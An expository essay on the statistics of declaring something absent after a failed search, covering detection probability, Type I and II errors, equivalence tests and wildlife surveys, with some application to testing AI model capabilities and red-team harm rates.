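# Claiming that something is absent after an unsuccessful search: error rates, null hypotheses and low power

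## What can go wrong when a search finds nothing

People often have to judge that something is absent because a search didn't find it. Ecologists declare ponds free of protected newts, eradication teams declare islands free of rats, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) declare that a model cannot do some dangerous thing. But some searches find nothing even when the target is there. The rate at which this happens can largely be calculated, and it is often higher than people expect.

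Suppose great crested newts live in a pond and a surveyor sees at least one on 30% of visits. That 30% is the detection probability, the chance that a single visit finds the target when it is present. If the visits are independent, five in a row will miss the newts with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The other 83% is the search sensitivity, the chance that the whole search finds the target at least once when it is present. So a surveyor who writes "no newts" after five non-detections will be wrong at about one in six occupied ponds.

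If an AI model succeeds at a task on 5% of its attempts, testers who stop at 20 attempts have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes, even though they would expect about 50 in 1,000 attempts.

The 30% figure is slightly pessimistic for real newts. *Detecting population changes in great crested newts*, by Griffiths and Sewell, estimated detection probabilities from five surveys at each of 24 sites in Wales and 23 in Kent. A visit to an occupied site found newts 56% to 68% of the time in Kent and 35% to 42% of the time in Wales. They calculated that a surveyor needed three or four visits in Kent and six or seven in Wales for 95% confidence. Britain's volunteer recording scheme for amphibians and reptiles used up to three visits a year, and at a detection rate of 38% per visit, three visits miss the newts about 24% of the time. *Science, statistics and surveys*, by Griffiths, Foster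 and colleagues (2015), reports that surveyors have wrongly recorded the species as absent from many British ponds because volunteers seldom use trapping, which is highly effective but requires training and a licence.

### Two ways to be wrong

A searcher who has found nothing can declare the target absent or decline to. Either choice can be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

| | Target present | Target absent |
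|---|---|---|
| **Searcher declares absence** | False absence | Correct |
| **Searcher does not declare absence** | Correct | Missed absence |

A false absence is the error of declaring a target absent when it is present. Ecologists already use the term. *Optimising biodiversity assessments by volunteers*, by Sewell, Beebee and Griffiths, describes false absences as a significant problem even in simple surveys that record only whether a species is there. A missed absence, which gets less attention, is the error of failing to declare a target absent when it is absent. For example, an eradication team keeps laying bait on an island with no rats left, or a developer waits another season to build beside a pond that has no newts.

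A surveyor can fall in the bottom row of the table without declaring the target present. After two blank visits, for example, they may write "not found" and leave the question open. That is a respectable answer, though clients dislike it. One ecological consultant told Griffiths and colleagues that a client who heard "95% certain" of absence would want to know why it was not 100%. No finite survey of a hard-to-see animal can provide 100% certainty, so a consultant who insisted on it would never declare absence. They would avoid every false absence but miss every true one. With a fixed amount of searching, a stricter standard for declaring absence makes false absences rarer and missed true absences more common. Only more or better searching can reduce both errors.

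### The statistical names for the errors

The statistical names for errors cause confusion here because they refer to hypotheses, not to whether newts are present. A null hypothesis is the hypothesis that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and α is the maximum rate of that error the researcher allows, often 5% by convention. A Type II error is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and β is its rate. Power is 1 − β, the chance that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The alternative has to be stated because power depends on it, for example on the size of the effect or the share of visits on which a newt turns up.

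In most fields the customary null hypothesis is that nothing is there. For the pond, the null hypothesis is that it has no newts. A single newt refutes this, so a surveyor who never mistakes another animal for a newt makes no Type I errors. If newts are present and each visit has a 30% chance of detecting them, five visits have a power of 83%, and β is 17%. A surveyor who treats the failure to reject the null hypothesis as a finding of absence will therefore record a false absence, which is a Type II error, at 17% of occupied ponds.

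The null hypothesis could instead be that newts live in the pond, with the surveyor rejecting it after five visits that find none. If newts are present, all five visits still miss them 17% of the time. A surveyor who then declares the pond empty has rejected a true null hypothesis, so the same mistake, with the same probability, is now a Type I error.

| Null hypothesis | False absence is a | Missed absence is a |
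|---|---|---|
| The target is absent | Type II error | Type I error |
| The target is present | Type I error | Type II error |

The relabelling matters because researchers set a stricter limit for Type I errors than for Type II errors, so the choice of null hypothesis determines whether false absence or false presence gets the stricter limit. Many fields regard 80% power as good practice, and Pawel, Heyard and colleagues point out in *Replication of null results* that a study designed for 80% power will give a null result 20% of the time when the assumed effect is real. A 17% risk of false absence is therefore acceptable as a Type II error, but it is more than three times the usual 5% limit for a Type I error. To meet that limit, the surveyor needs nine blank visits instead of five (0.7⁹ is about 4%).

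When absence is the null hypothesis, researchers can also get the answer they want by searching badly. Some large replication projects have counted a finding of "no effect" as replicated if neither the original study nor its repeat reached statistical significance. Pawel and colleagues found that researchers can almost always satisfy this rule by making the repeat small enough, and that the rule does not limit the rate of false claims of absence.

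This is why researchers are advised to report a search's power when it finds nothing. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that AI models improve by training themselves, requires this for every comparison that shows no difference, and its own results show why. One of its tests had an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 0.024. The highest success rate that any self-trained model reached on problems where the original model had scored zero was 1 in 128, or about 0.008, which is too low for the test to detect reliably.

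### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Anyone who argues from a failed search is likely to meet the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) cites a version that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, offered in 2002 about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The saying is false as a general rule, and a short probability argument shows why.

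Write H for the hypothesis that the target is present and E for the event of finding it. Before the search, the probability of H is a weighted average of two numbers, the probability it will have after a find and the probability it will have after a failure:

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

If finding a target would raise the probability that it is present, failing to find it must lower that probability, if only slightly, because the probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after each outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, using the testimony of Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, to a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner observed that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign,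 since it suggested that a secret "Fifth Column" was waiting for its moment. A Fifth Column might have waited, but the absence of sabotage was even more likely if there were no saboteurs, so it was evidence against Warren's theory.

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence the more likely it was to succeed if the target were present. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of finding nothing if the target is present, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it is absent. A ratio of 1 means that the failed search is no evidence at all, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence of absence. For the five pond visits the ratio is 0.17, because a search of a pond without newts always finds none, misidentification aside. For the model's 20 failed attempts it is 0.36, if the alternative is a model that never succeeds. If a Fifth Column would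 have had a 10% chance of acting by February 1942, the lack of sabotage that Warren cited had a ratio of 0.9, which made it very weak evidence of absence.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation reported for the trial called for 1,800 patients. The investigators enrolled 100, found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. With 100 patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the investigators cared about was real. A test at the usual 5% level has the same chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A nonsignificant result was therefore 95% likely either way, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the result gave no evidence for either possibility. The trial's confidence interval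 was also wide, allowing for a difference of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

People can die because of this mistake. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant benefit, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the value of streptokinase.

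When the target is rare, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1, even if the search seems large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts. For a harm rate of 1 in 100 compared with half that rate, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which is good evidence for the lower rate. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 compared with half that rate, the ratio is 0.77, so the same result is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

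Brown and Key argue that absence of evidence supports absence where the method is sound and where one could reasonably expect to find evidence if the hypothesis were true. Their easy cases are keys that are not on the bookshelf and Vulcan, a planet that would have explained the disturbances in Mercury's orbit. They then turn to the harder case of pain in fish. They argue that nobody has found in fish the neural circuits that vertebrates need to feel pain, so we should conclude that fish do not feel it. Critics answer that some unidentified region of the fish brain might produce pain. The two sides disagree about how probable the failure to find these circuits would be if fish did feel pain, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. If pain can arise from unfamiliar circuits, then a failure to find the familiar ones is nearly as probable in a fish that feels pain as in one that does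 not. Brown and Key reply that the burden of proof rests on those who say that fish feel pain, but this is a choice of null hypothesis and adds no evidence.

### A species and a capability are different targets

A pond either has newts or does not, and catching one shows that it does. Standard methods for estimating how many sites a species occupies assume that a site's status does not change during the survey, as a software guide from the United States Geological Survey (USGS) notes. This assumption can fail for an animal with a large range, which may be elsewhere in the week of the visits. If the assumption holds, presence is a fact about the pond, and detection probability describes how well the surveyor can find newts there. A brighter torch raises the detection probability without changing whether newts are present.

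An AI model's ability to do a task is usually a matter of degree, measured as a success rate under stated conditions. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, gives each model three runs at a task. The task is within the model's "capability ceiling" if the model succeeds at least once, and within its "reliability floor" if it succeeds all three times. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task has a 14% chance of passing the ceiling test and a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing the floor test. Whether it "can do" the task depends on which standard the speaker has in mind.

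On the philosophical account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a model has a capability when, roughly, it would "reliably succeed" if it "tried". This doesn't specify how reliable the model must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects reasoning, sets explicit thresholds. It treats a task as effectively impossible for a model if the success rate is below about 0.023, because after no successes in 128 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 3/128. A task counts as feasible only above a second, higher threshold, set to exclude lucky guesses. Tasks between the two thresholds belong to neither group.

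A capability is "absent" if its success rate is below a threshold rate, p₀, the lowest rate that would matter in practice. No finite run of failures can show that a rate is exactly zero, and for most purposes this isn't necessary. The right p₀ depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A model that works 1% of the time may be good enough for someone who can retry easily and recognise a success, but not for someone who gets only one try. The same 20 failures are therefore much stronger evidence of absence when p₀ is high than when it is low. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 attempts about 1% of the time if p₀ is 20%, 36% of the time if p₀ is 5%, and 82% of the time if p₀ is 1%.

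The second difficulty is the phrase "under stated conditions". Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind, how they sample the model's output, and elicitation, which is the effort (prompts, tools, training, computing time) they spend on bringing out what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts with a bare prompt and on 20% with good tools. If p₀ is 5%, the same model counts as lacking the capability in the first set-up and having it in the second. Testers who tried only the bare prompt could run it ten thousand times, measure the 0.5% rate precisely, and still learn little about what a user with better tools would get.

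## Which hypothesis has to be disproved

Suppose testers have fixed the test conditions and set the threshold rate at 10%, so that a model "lacks" a capability if it succeeds on fewer than 10% of attempts. The model then fails all 20 of its attempts. Whether the testers call the capability absent depends on which hypothesis has to be disproved.

If the null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, 20 failures don't contradict it, and in practice the testers will treat the capability as absent. Suppose instead that the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds on at least 10% of attempts. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That is above the usual α of 5%, so the testers can't reject this null hypothesis either, and they can't rule the capability out. To reject it, they would need 29 straight failures (0.9²⁹ is about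 4.7%, while 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2%).

Testers can fail to reject the customary null hypothesis when a model sometimes succeeds. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% gets four or more successes in 20 attempts about 13% of the time, and five or more about 4% of the time. Testers therefore need at least five successes to reject "below 10%" at the 5% level. A model that succeeded four times out of 20, an observed rate of 20%, would still be labelled "absent".

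More attempts make the choice of null hypothesis less important:

| Number of successes | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects "10% or more" | No result does | 0 to 4 |
| Rejects neither hypothesis | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 |
| Rejects "below 10%" | 5 or more | 16 or more |

In the middle row, the choice of null hypothesis alone determines the verdict. With 20 attempts, every result that might tempt someone to claim absence falls in that row.

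### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Equivalence tests already take presence as the null hypothesis. They assume that an effect is large enough to matter, and researchers may claim absence only if the data reject that assumption. The method comes from clinical trials, where researchers wanted to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment worked about as well as the established one.

The researcher first chooses a margin Δ and counts effects between −Δ and +Δ as absent for practical purposes. A meaningful effect could lie on either side of that range, so the standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One has the null hypothesis that the effect is +Δ or more, and the other that it is −Δ or less. The researcher runs each test at level α and declares equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. The larger p-value is the p-value for the whole procedure. Running two tests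 requires no correction to α, because both have to reject and the true effect can lie beyond only one margin.

A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its tail. Suppose two studies both estimate a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between groups, and the margin is 0.5. If the first study has a standard error of 0.2, its 90% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43, and the researcher can claim equivalence. If the second has a standard error of 0.4, its interval runs from −0.56 to 0.76, and the researcher can't claim equivalence. In an ordinary test, neither study's difference would be statistically significant.

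A non-inferiority test is one-sided. A new drug may be better than the old one by any amount, but must not be worse by more than the margin. The 29-attempt test is also one-sided, because a success rate can't fall below zero.

The conclusion then depends on the margin. First10EM's *You don't understand non-inferiority trials and neither do I*, a post on a medical blog, recommends that investigators state the conclusions of these trials as a trade-off, saying how much worse an outcome they will accept in return for a given saving or a simpler treatment. This wording makes clear that the margin is a judgment about what matters, which no statistical formula can supply.

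Pawel and colleagues recommend that people who know the subject set the margin before the study and write it into a registered protocol. Some fields have conventional margins. Studies of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent commonly use a ratio of 1.25, and cancer trials often use 1.3. These ratios correspond to differences of roughly 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations, which are strict limits, given that psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 "small".

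A margin offers much less protection if testers choose it after seeing the results. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, they could raise their threshold rate from 10% to 14% and declare the capability absent without running another attempt, since 0.86²⁰ is just under 5%.

### Fifteen null results in cancer biology

Pawel and colleagues applied equivalence tests to the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published laboratory experiments. The project treated 15 of the original effects as null results. Like some other projects, it counted a null result as replicated when neither the original study nor the replication reached significance, and by that rule 11 of the 15 replications succeeded.

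Pawel and colleagues set a margin of 0.74 standard deviations in their re-analysis, which a textbook on equivalence testing classes as liberal. To pass, a pair needed both the original study and its repeat to reject an effect outside the margin at the 5% level. If the true effect lay outside the margin, both studies would pass by mistake at most 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). Only four of the 15 pairs passed. The other 11 supported neither the absence nor the presence of an effect.

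Under its rule, the project counted pairs of studies with very different results as successful replications of "no effect". In one pair, both studies had fairly large samples and found small effects. Their TOST p-values were 0.06 and 0.04, so the pair narrowly failed the equivalence test. In another, both studies had very small samples and estimated effects so large that they fell outside even the liberal margin. Their TOST p-values were 0.75 and 0.88.

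Pawel and colleagues chose their margin after the data had been collected, which they acknowledge is controversial, so they repeated the analysis with other margins. At every margin up to one standard deviation, fewer than half of the pairs passed. Matching the project's 11 successes required a margin of more than two standard deviations, which would treat very large effects as absent. They also tried a Bayesian method that compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. With a lenient standard for evidence of no effect, one of the 15 pairs passed.

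The project chose its sample sizes so that each repeat had at least 80% power to detect the effect estimated in the original. It didn't plan the studies to show that an effect was absent, which typically takes a larger sample than showing that it is present, so these results don't mean the experiments were careless.

The re-analysis also covered four pairs of null results from psychology and experimental philosophy, and the two rules disagreed about every pair. Three pairs were non-significant in both studies but too imprecise to show equivalence. The fourth failed the non-significance rule because its repeat found an effect that was clearly not zero, but it passed the equivalence test because that effect was clearly too small to matter. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that relying on an ordinary significance test can lead researchers to reject a well-supported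 claim of practical absence as well as accept a poorly supported one.

### Passing a test of an assumption

Researchers make a similar mistake when they test the assumptions behind their own methods, find no significant violation, and conclude that the assumptions hold. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) criticise this habit in *Seeking evidence of absence*.

Economists often do this when they study the effects of policies. Suppose one state raises its cigarette tax and a neighbouring state does not. A researcher can estimate the effect of the increase by comparing the change in smoking in the two states, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimate is sound only if smoking would have followed parallel trends in both states without the increase. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the trends differed before the increase. If the earlier data are short and noisy, the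 check can easily miss even a serious difference in trends.

Bilinski and Hatfield, among others, have proposed reversing the test, so that the null hypothesis is that the earlier trends differed by a large amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of these methods, calls this an improvement because the reversed test is sure to have power against large violations. But the review adds that passing it does not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect of the policy. This is partly because the test covers only the period before the policy, and two states that moved in parallel until then can diverge in the year of the tax for an unrelated reason.

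Bilinski and Hatfield found another problem with the reversed test: it keeps to its stated Type I error rate but has low power to rule out many violations that would matter in practice. A researcher whose assumption is true will often be unable to show it. They suggest that a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion would change if the assumption were wrong by various amounts, may be more appropriate than any test. The method in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) does not try to validate the assumption of exactly parallel trends either, but replaces it with one about how to extrapolate from the period before the policy.

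Searches rest on untested assumptions too. The 17% chance of missing newts on all five visits to a pond assumes that the visits are independent. If a surveyor makes all five in one cold week, when the newts are hiding, they may be more like a single visit, which has a 70% chance of missing the newts. With data from only a handful of ponds, a non-significant test for dependence would not be a good reason to report 17%. It would be more honest to report a range of 17% to 70%, depending on how alike the visits were.

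### Animals as lacking an ability until proven otherwise

Psychologists and philosophers who study animal minds have argued at length about the null hypothesis. An experimenter testing whether chimpanzees understand what others can see usually takes the null hypothesis to be that they don't. Samples in this field are often small, so experimenters often fail to reject the null hypothesis.

Many researchers then report the failure to reject the null hypothesis as a discovery that there is no effect. Farrar et al. (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles whose titles or abstracts made a claim based on a non-significant result. Forty-four titles contained such a claim, and 37 of them presented it as the absence of an effect. According to one title, marmosets evaluate social interactions between humans but Japanese monkeys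 "do not". Of 119 results that authors correctly described as non-significant in the results section, they presented 67 as "no effect" in the abstract. The p-values were consistent with low-powered tests missing real effects. The coding was strict, since it counted "we found no evidence of an effect" as a claim of no effect. Some authors probably meant only that they had found no evidence, but the title about Japanese monkeys explicitly claimed an absence.

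In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, Andrews and Huss (2014) ask whether statistical method justifies this lopsided caution. Anthropomorphism is crediting an animal with a human trait it lacks, and anthropectomy is denying it one it has. Psychology students learn that Type I errors are worse than Type II errors. If the null hypothesis is that the animal lacks the trait, anthropomorphism is a Type I error and so seems to be the worse mistake.

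Andrews and Huss reply in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that whether a Type II error is milder depends on what the term means. If it means failing to reject a false null hypothesis, the researcher has asserted nothing false and the error is milder, but a researcher who relies on this must stay agnostic. If it means accepting a false null hypothesis, the researcher has made a false claim, which is no milder than any other. They call a false absence, the claim that no animals have a trait when some do, a "Type-IIA error". They point out that sceptics about animal minds make such claims, and quote a paper on humans' ability to reinterpret the world symbolically: "Nonhuman animals didn't (and still don't) get it".

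This is a good argument against inferring "not there" from "not shown", but it leaves open which null hypothesis to use. Andrews and Huss note that a textbook rule, to pick the dullest outcome, doesn't help, because some people would be amazed if apes could infer others' mental states, while others would be amazed if such close relatives lacked all our psychological traits. The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks shared ancestry makes similarity the natural default. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli answers that insisting on similarity would prevent researchers from investigating whatever is distinctive about humans or chimpanzees.

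Andrews and Huss conclude that neither null hypothesis has a direct epistemic advantage, but this leaves room for practical reasons to choose one. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this form of testing, thought the choice was a practical one. They compared it to a court deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose (quoted in Bausman and Halina, 2018, *Not null enough*). The dilemma also leaves out power. If an experiment had a 95% chance of revealing an ability, a researcher who fails to find it can deny the ability with a known and fairly small risk of error, whichever hypothesis was the null.

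In *Experiment and Animal Minds*, Mikhalevich (2015) argues that comparative psychologists underattribute sophisticated cognition to animals because they take the most parsimonious hypothesis as the null. She proposes using the hypothesis best supported by the evidence instead. This would keep the usual controls on error while taking account of what is already known about an animal's brain, behaviour and ancestry.

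A hypothesis gains a large advantage from being the null, even if the evidence favours it only slightly. If earlier evidence favours "chimpanzees understand seeing" by 55 to 45, making it the null hypothesis requires the other side to meet a 5% standard of proof. The two sides will also disagree about which hypothesis has the lead. In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey contrasts this case-by-case choice with evidentialism, in which researchers use no default and weigh the evidence for each model. Evidentialism handles a 55 to 45 lead better because it gives the lead no more weight than the evidence supports.

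### Morgan's Canon and the defence from parsimony

Sceptics justify their null hypothesis with Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule in the study of animal behaviour that researchers should prefer explanations involving the simplest psychological processes. On this view, a simple explanation should stand until an experiment rules it out.

In a 2000 experiment, researchers placed a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a cage containing two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates obtained the hidden piece more often, which suggests that they understood what the dominant could see. But they might only have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that a dominant goes for food when nothing blocks the line from its eyes to the food. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli call this kind of explanation the null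 hypothesis and say researchers must falsify it before claiming that animals understand minds. They also conclude that the available evidence suggests non-human animals reason only about what they can observe.

Bausman and Halina call the behaviour-reading hypothesis a "pseudo-null". The statistical null hypothesis in such an experiment is that the difference between conditions is due to chance variation, from sources like the order of trials or the placement of food. Researchers can measure that variation and so calculate how often it would produce a difference as large as the one they saw. The behaviour-reading hypothesis makes no such prediction. It is a rival account of what goes on in the chimpanzee's head, and its supporters usually fit it to the results afterwards. There is therefore no reason to give it the special treatment that a statistical null hypothesis gets.

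Failing to reject even a real null hypothesis is seldom a good reason to believe it. When physicists looked for the Higgs boson, they had to show that known background processes were very unlikely to have produced their data. Bausman and Halina observe that if the physicists had failed, they would have lacked evidence for the boson, but they would not have discovered the background processes, which everyone already knew about.

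A defender of parsimony can reply that simpler hypotheses have earned default status before any experiment begins, and that an experiment is faulty if it can't rule out the simpler hypothesis. Mikhalevich explains this sceptical view in her commentary on Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*.

For this to work, the sceptic needs a reason to think that simpler hypotheses about animals are more often true, and it isn't obvious how to measure simplicity. Behaviour reading removes the inference from what a rival does to what it sees, but it may need a new rule for every new experiment, whereas one understanding of seeing could cover them all. Evolutionary arguments don't settle where the burden of proof lies either, since some sceptics use them to put it on complex hypotheses, while de Waal uses them to put it on those who claim a difference between humans and apes.

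Halina proposes another standard, that data support a hypothesis only if the test could have shown it to be false. Her example is a runner who weighs the same before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The reading supports the claim that the runner lost no more than five kilograms, but not that they lost no more than half a kilogram. Halina argues that the chimpanzee experiments could have shown the mind-reading hypothesis to be false, but not the behaviour-reading hypothesis, because supporters of the latter accept both positive and negative results as compatible with it.

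The philosopher Robert Lurz replies that the food experiment could not have shown mind reading to be false if behaviour reading were true, because a subordinate that tracks only the dominant's line of gaze will choose the hidden food, just as one that understands seeing will. He is right about this experiment, since if both hypotheses predict the result equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the result favours neither. But then the result doesn't support the claim that chimpanzees lack the ability, and Penn and Povinelli's conclusion goes too far. Lurz asks for experiments in which the two hypotheses make different predictions. *In Defense of Fishing* (Byrne, 2021) suggests that researchers can sometimes avoid the bias in choosing a null hypothesis by collecting more and better observations before they test anything.

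Sceptics make one complaint that their critics largely accept. Blumberg (2007), in *Anthropomorphism and Evidence*, objects that many psychologists build theories on concepts they have never tied to anything measurable. Andrews and Huss agree that researchers should define a trait carefully before asking whether an animal has it. Without a definition, researchers can't say how strongly an animal with the trait should respond in an experiment, so they can't set a margin for an equivalence test.

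### Objections to starting from presence

One could require anyone who claims absence to disprove presence first. An objection is that nobody could do this, because no finite number of failures can show that a success rate is zero.

Setting a threshold rate solves this problem. The null hypothesis becomes "the success rate is 10% or more", and 29 failures can reject it. This works only if someone can defend the threshold. For a dangerous capability, testers can ask what success rate would be useful to an attacker. For a chimpanzee's understanding of sight, researchers would have to say how much more often an animal with that understanding should choose the hidden food, and existing theories may not be precise enough. If they aren't, the experiment can't establish absence, and the researchers should say so.

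The other objection is that a weak study could not show that any model lacks the ability. A laboratory that made only ten attempts per model could never reject "10% or more", even for a model with no ability at all. More attempts don't fully solve the problem if the rule requires every attempt to fail. A model with a true success rate of 5%, half the threshold, will succeed at least once in 29 attempts about 77% of the time, and each such case is a missed absence.

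Part of the reply is that failing to rule out presence doesn't show presence. Andrews and Huss's distinction between withholding a claim and making a false one applies to either null hypothesis. Testers can run both tests and report "inconclusive" when neither test rejects its null hypothesis. At a threshold of 10%, both no successes and four successes in 20 attempts would then be inconclusive.

That works for a journal article, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model or stop laying bait. An inconclusive result leaves the default in place, so someone has to choose a default. One reason to choose presence is that a default of absence rewards weak searches. If presence is the default, a developer who wants to declare a model safe has to run enough attempts to rule the capability out, and developers are usually well placed to run more.

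This reason is weaker where searching takes a lot of time or money and a missed absence does real harm. Searchers may then need a looser standard of proof, which they can adopt without making absence the null hypothesis again. Testers who can make only 20 attempts, and see 20 failures, can declare that the success rate is below 10% if they accept a false-absence risk of up to 12%. They should choose that limit before the test and publish it with the result, so that anyone who thinks 12% is too high can ask for nine more attempts.

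## How likely the search was to find its target

Testers who ask whether a model succeeds on at least 10% of attempts can calculate the chance of 20 straight failures at that rate without measuring anything, because they chose the 10%. For a newt survey, someone must first measure how often a visit finds newts when they are present. If that estimate is too high, the surveyor will stop too early and be too sure that the pond has no newts.

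### From one visit to a whole search

The calculation for five pond visits extends to any detection probability p and any number n of independent visits. All n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the search sensitivity is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To plan a search, the surveyor starts from the largest acceptable chance of a miss, β, and asks how many visits will bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to it. Taking logarithms gives

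n = ln β / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole visit. With p = 0.3 and β = 5% the formula gives 8.4, which is why the newt surveyor needed nine blank visits. When p is small, 95% sensitivity takes roughly 3/p visits, so a target that is half as easy to find takes about twice as many.

Ahizi, Kouman and colleagues (2021), in *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians*, applied this formula to 38 sites in Côte d'Ivoire, where they looked at night for crocodiles' eyes shining in torchlight. At an occupied site, a survey found the slender-snouted crocodile 75% of the time and the West African crocodile 81% of the time, so two blank surveys were enough to infer absence with 90% confidence. *Modeling Disease Vector Occurrence when Detection Is Imperfect*, a study of disease-carrying bugs in Amazonian palm trees, estimated detection probabilities ranging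 from 0.05 for traps in Brazil to 0.82 for searches by hand in Ecuador. For 95% sensitivity, the formula requires 59 rounds of trapping in Brazil or two hand searches in Ecuador.

The formula holds only if every visit has the same chance of success, the visits are independent and the target stays put. Ahizi and colleagues assumed all three conditions, but they surveyed each site on three to five consecutive nights, and slender-snouted crocodiles showed some sign of having become warier by the fourth night.

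If the visits differ in known ways, the surveyor can multiply their separate chances of a miss. *Using presence-only and presence–absence data to estimate the current and potential distributions* combines dung transects, searches for other signs and cameras in this way. If the differences are only between visits, using the average detection probability is also safe, because it overstates the chance that every visit misses. Two visits with detection probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 both miss 45% of the time, while two visits at the average of 0.3 both miss 49% of the time.

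Differences between ponds that persist from visit to visit are a more serious problem. Suppose half of the occupied ponds have a detection probability of 0.1 on every visit and the other half have 0.5. Five visits will miss the newts at 31% of occupied ponds, but the formula gives 17% when it uses the average probability of 0.3.

The surveyor also has to look in enough places. *Detecting target species* (Delgado, 2022) starts from a standard formula for sampling a large area in small plots. If animals are scattered at random with an average of λ per plot, n plots will all be empty with probability e^(−λn), so a surveyor who accepts a probability β of missing the species needs −ln β / λ plots. At one animal per 1,000 plots and a 5% chance of a miss, the surveyor needs 2,996 plots. But the formula assumes that the surveyor sees every animal in a plot and that the animals don't cluster. A surveyor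 who overlooks half of the animals needs about 6,000 plots, and if the animals live in groups of five, even a surveyor who sees every animal needs about 15,000. Delgado extends the formula to cover both problems.

### Grass snakes on Jersey

Ward, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, looked for grass snakes on Jersey, in the Channel Islands. They walked set routes and checked under refuges (sheets of roofing felt, bitumen or tin that snakes shelter beneath). They surveyed 14 places, five of them in both 2014 and 2015, and counted those five twice, for a total of 19 sites. Detection probability rose with the number of refuges. They used an average of 95 per site, compared with the ten or so that the national volunteer scheme uses on the island.

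| | 95 refuges per site | 10 refuges per site |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability per visit | 0.33 (0.23–0.45) | 0.19 (0.10–0.33) |
| Visits for 80% confidence | 4 (3–6) | 8 (4–16) |
| Visits for 90% confidence | 6 (4–9) | 11 (6–23) |
| Visits for 95% confidence | 7 (5–12) | 15 (7–30) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. "Confidence" of absence here means search sensitivity. The probability that a site has no snakes also depends on how likely it was to have them in the first place.

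The seven visits are slightly too few. If p is exactly 0.33, the formula gives 7.5 visits, and seven leave a 6% chance of missing the snakes. The uncertainty about p matters more. If the true p is 0.23, the bottom of the interval, the chance of missing them in seven visits is 16%. With ten refuges and a true p of 0.10, it is 21% even after 15 visits.

Volunteers in the scheme are asked to make about four visits a season. At a detection probability of 0.19 per visit, volunteers who make four visits miss the snakes at 43% of occupied sites. They recorded four grass snakes on Jersey between 2007 and 2012, whereas Ward and colleagues identified 43 individuals in two years.

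Their own survey also made too few visits to many sites. By their calculation, four of the 19 sites had too few visits for an unsuccessful search to rule out snakes with 80% confidence, nine had too few for 90%, and 13 had too few for 95%. This doesn't matter at the 11 sites where they found snakes, because one snake is enough to show that a site is occupied. But six of the eight sites where they found none were among the 13, so after 132 surveys they could declare only two sites empty with 95% confidence.

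Snakes may arrive or leave between visits that are far apart, but visits that are close together aren't independent, because a snake that is down a burrow on Monday may still be there on Tuesday. Ward and colleagues left at least seven days between visits. In a parallel study they radio-tracked 16 grass snakes, which stayed within small ranges but spent 84% of their time hidden in burrows or dense vegetation.

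### Measuring the detection probability

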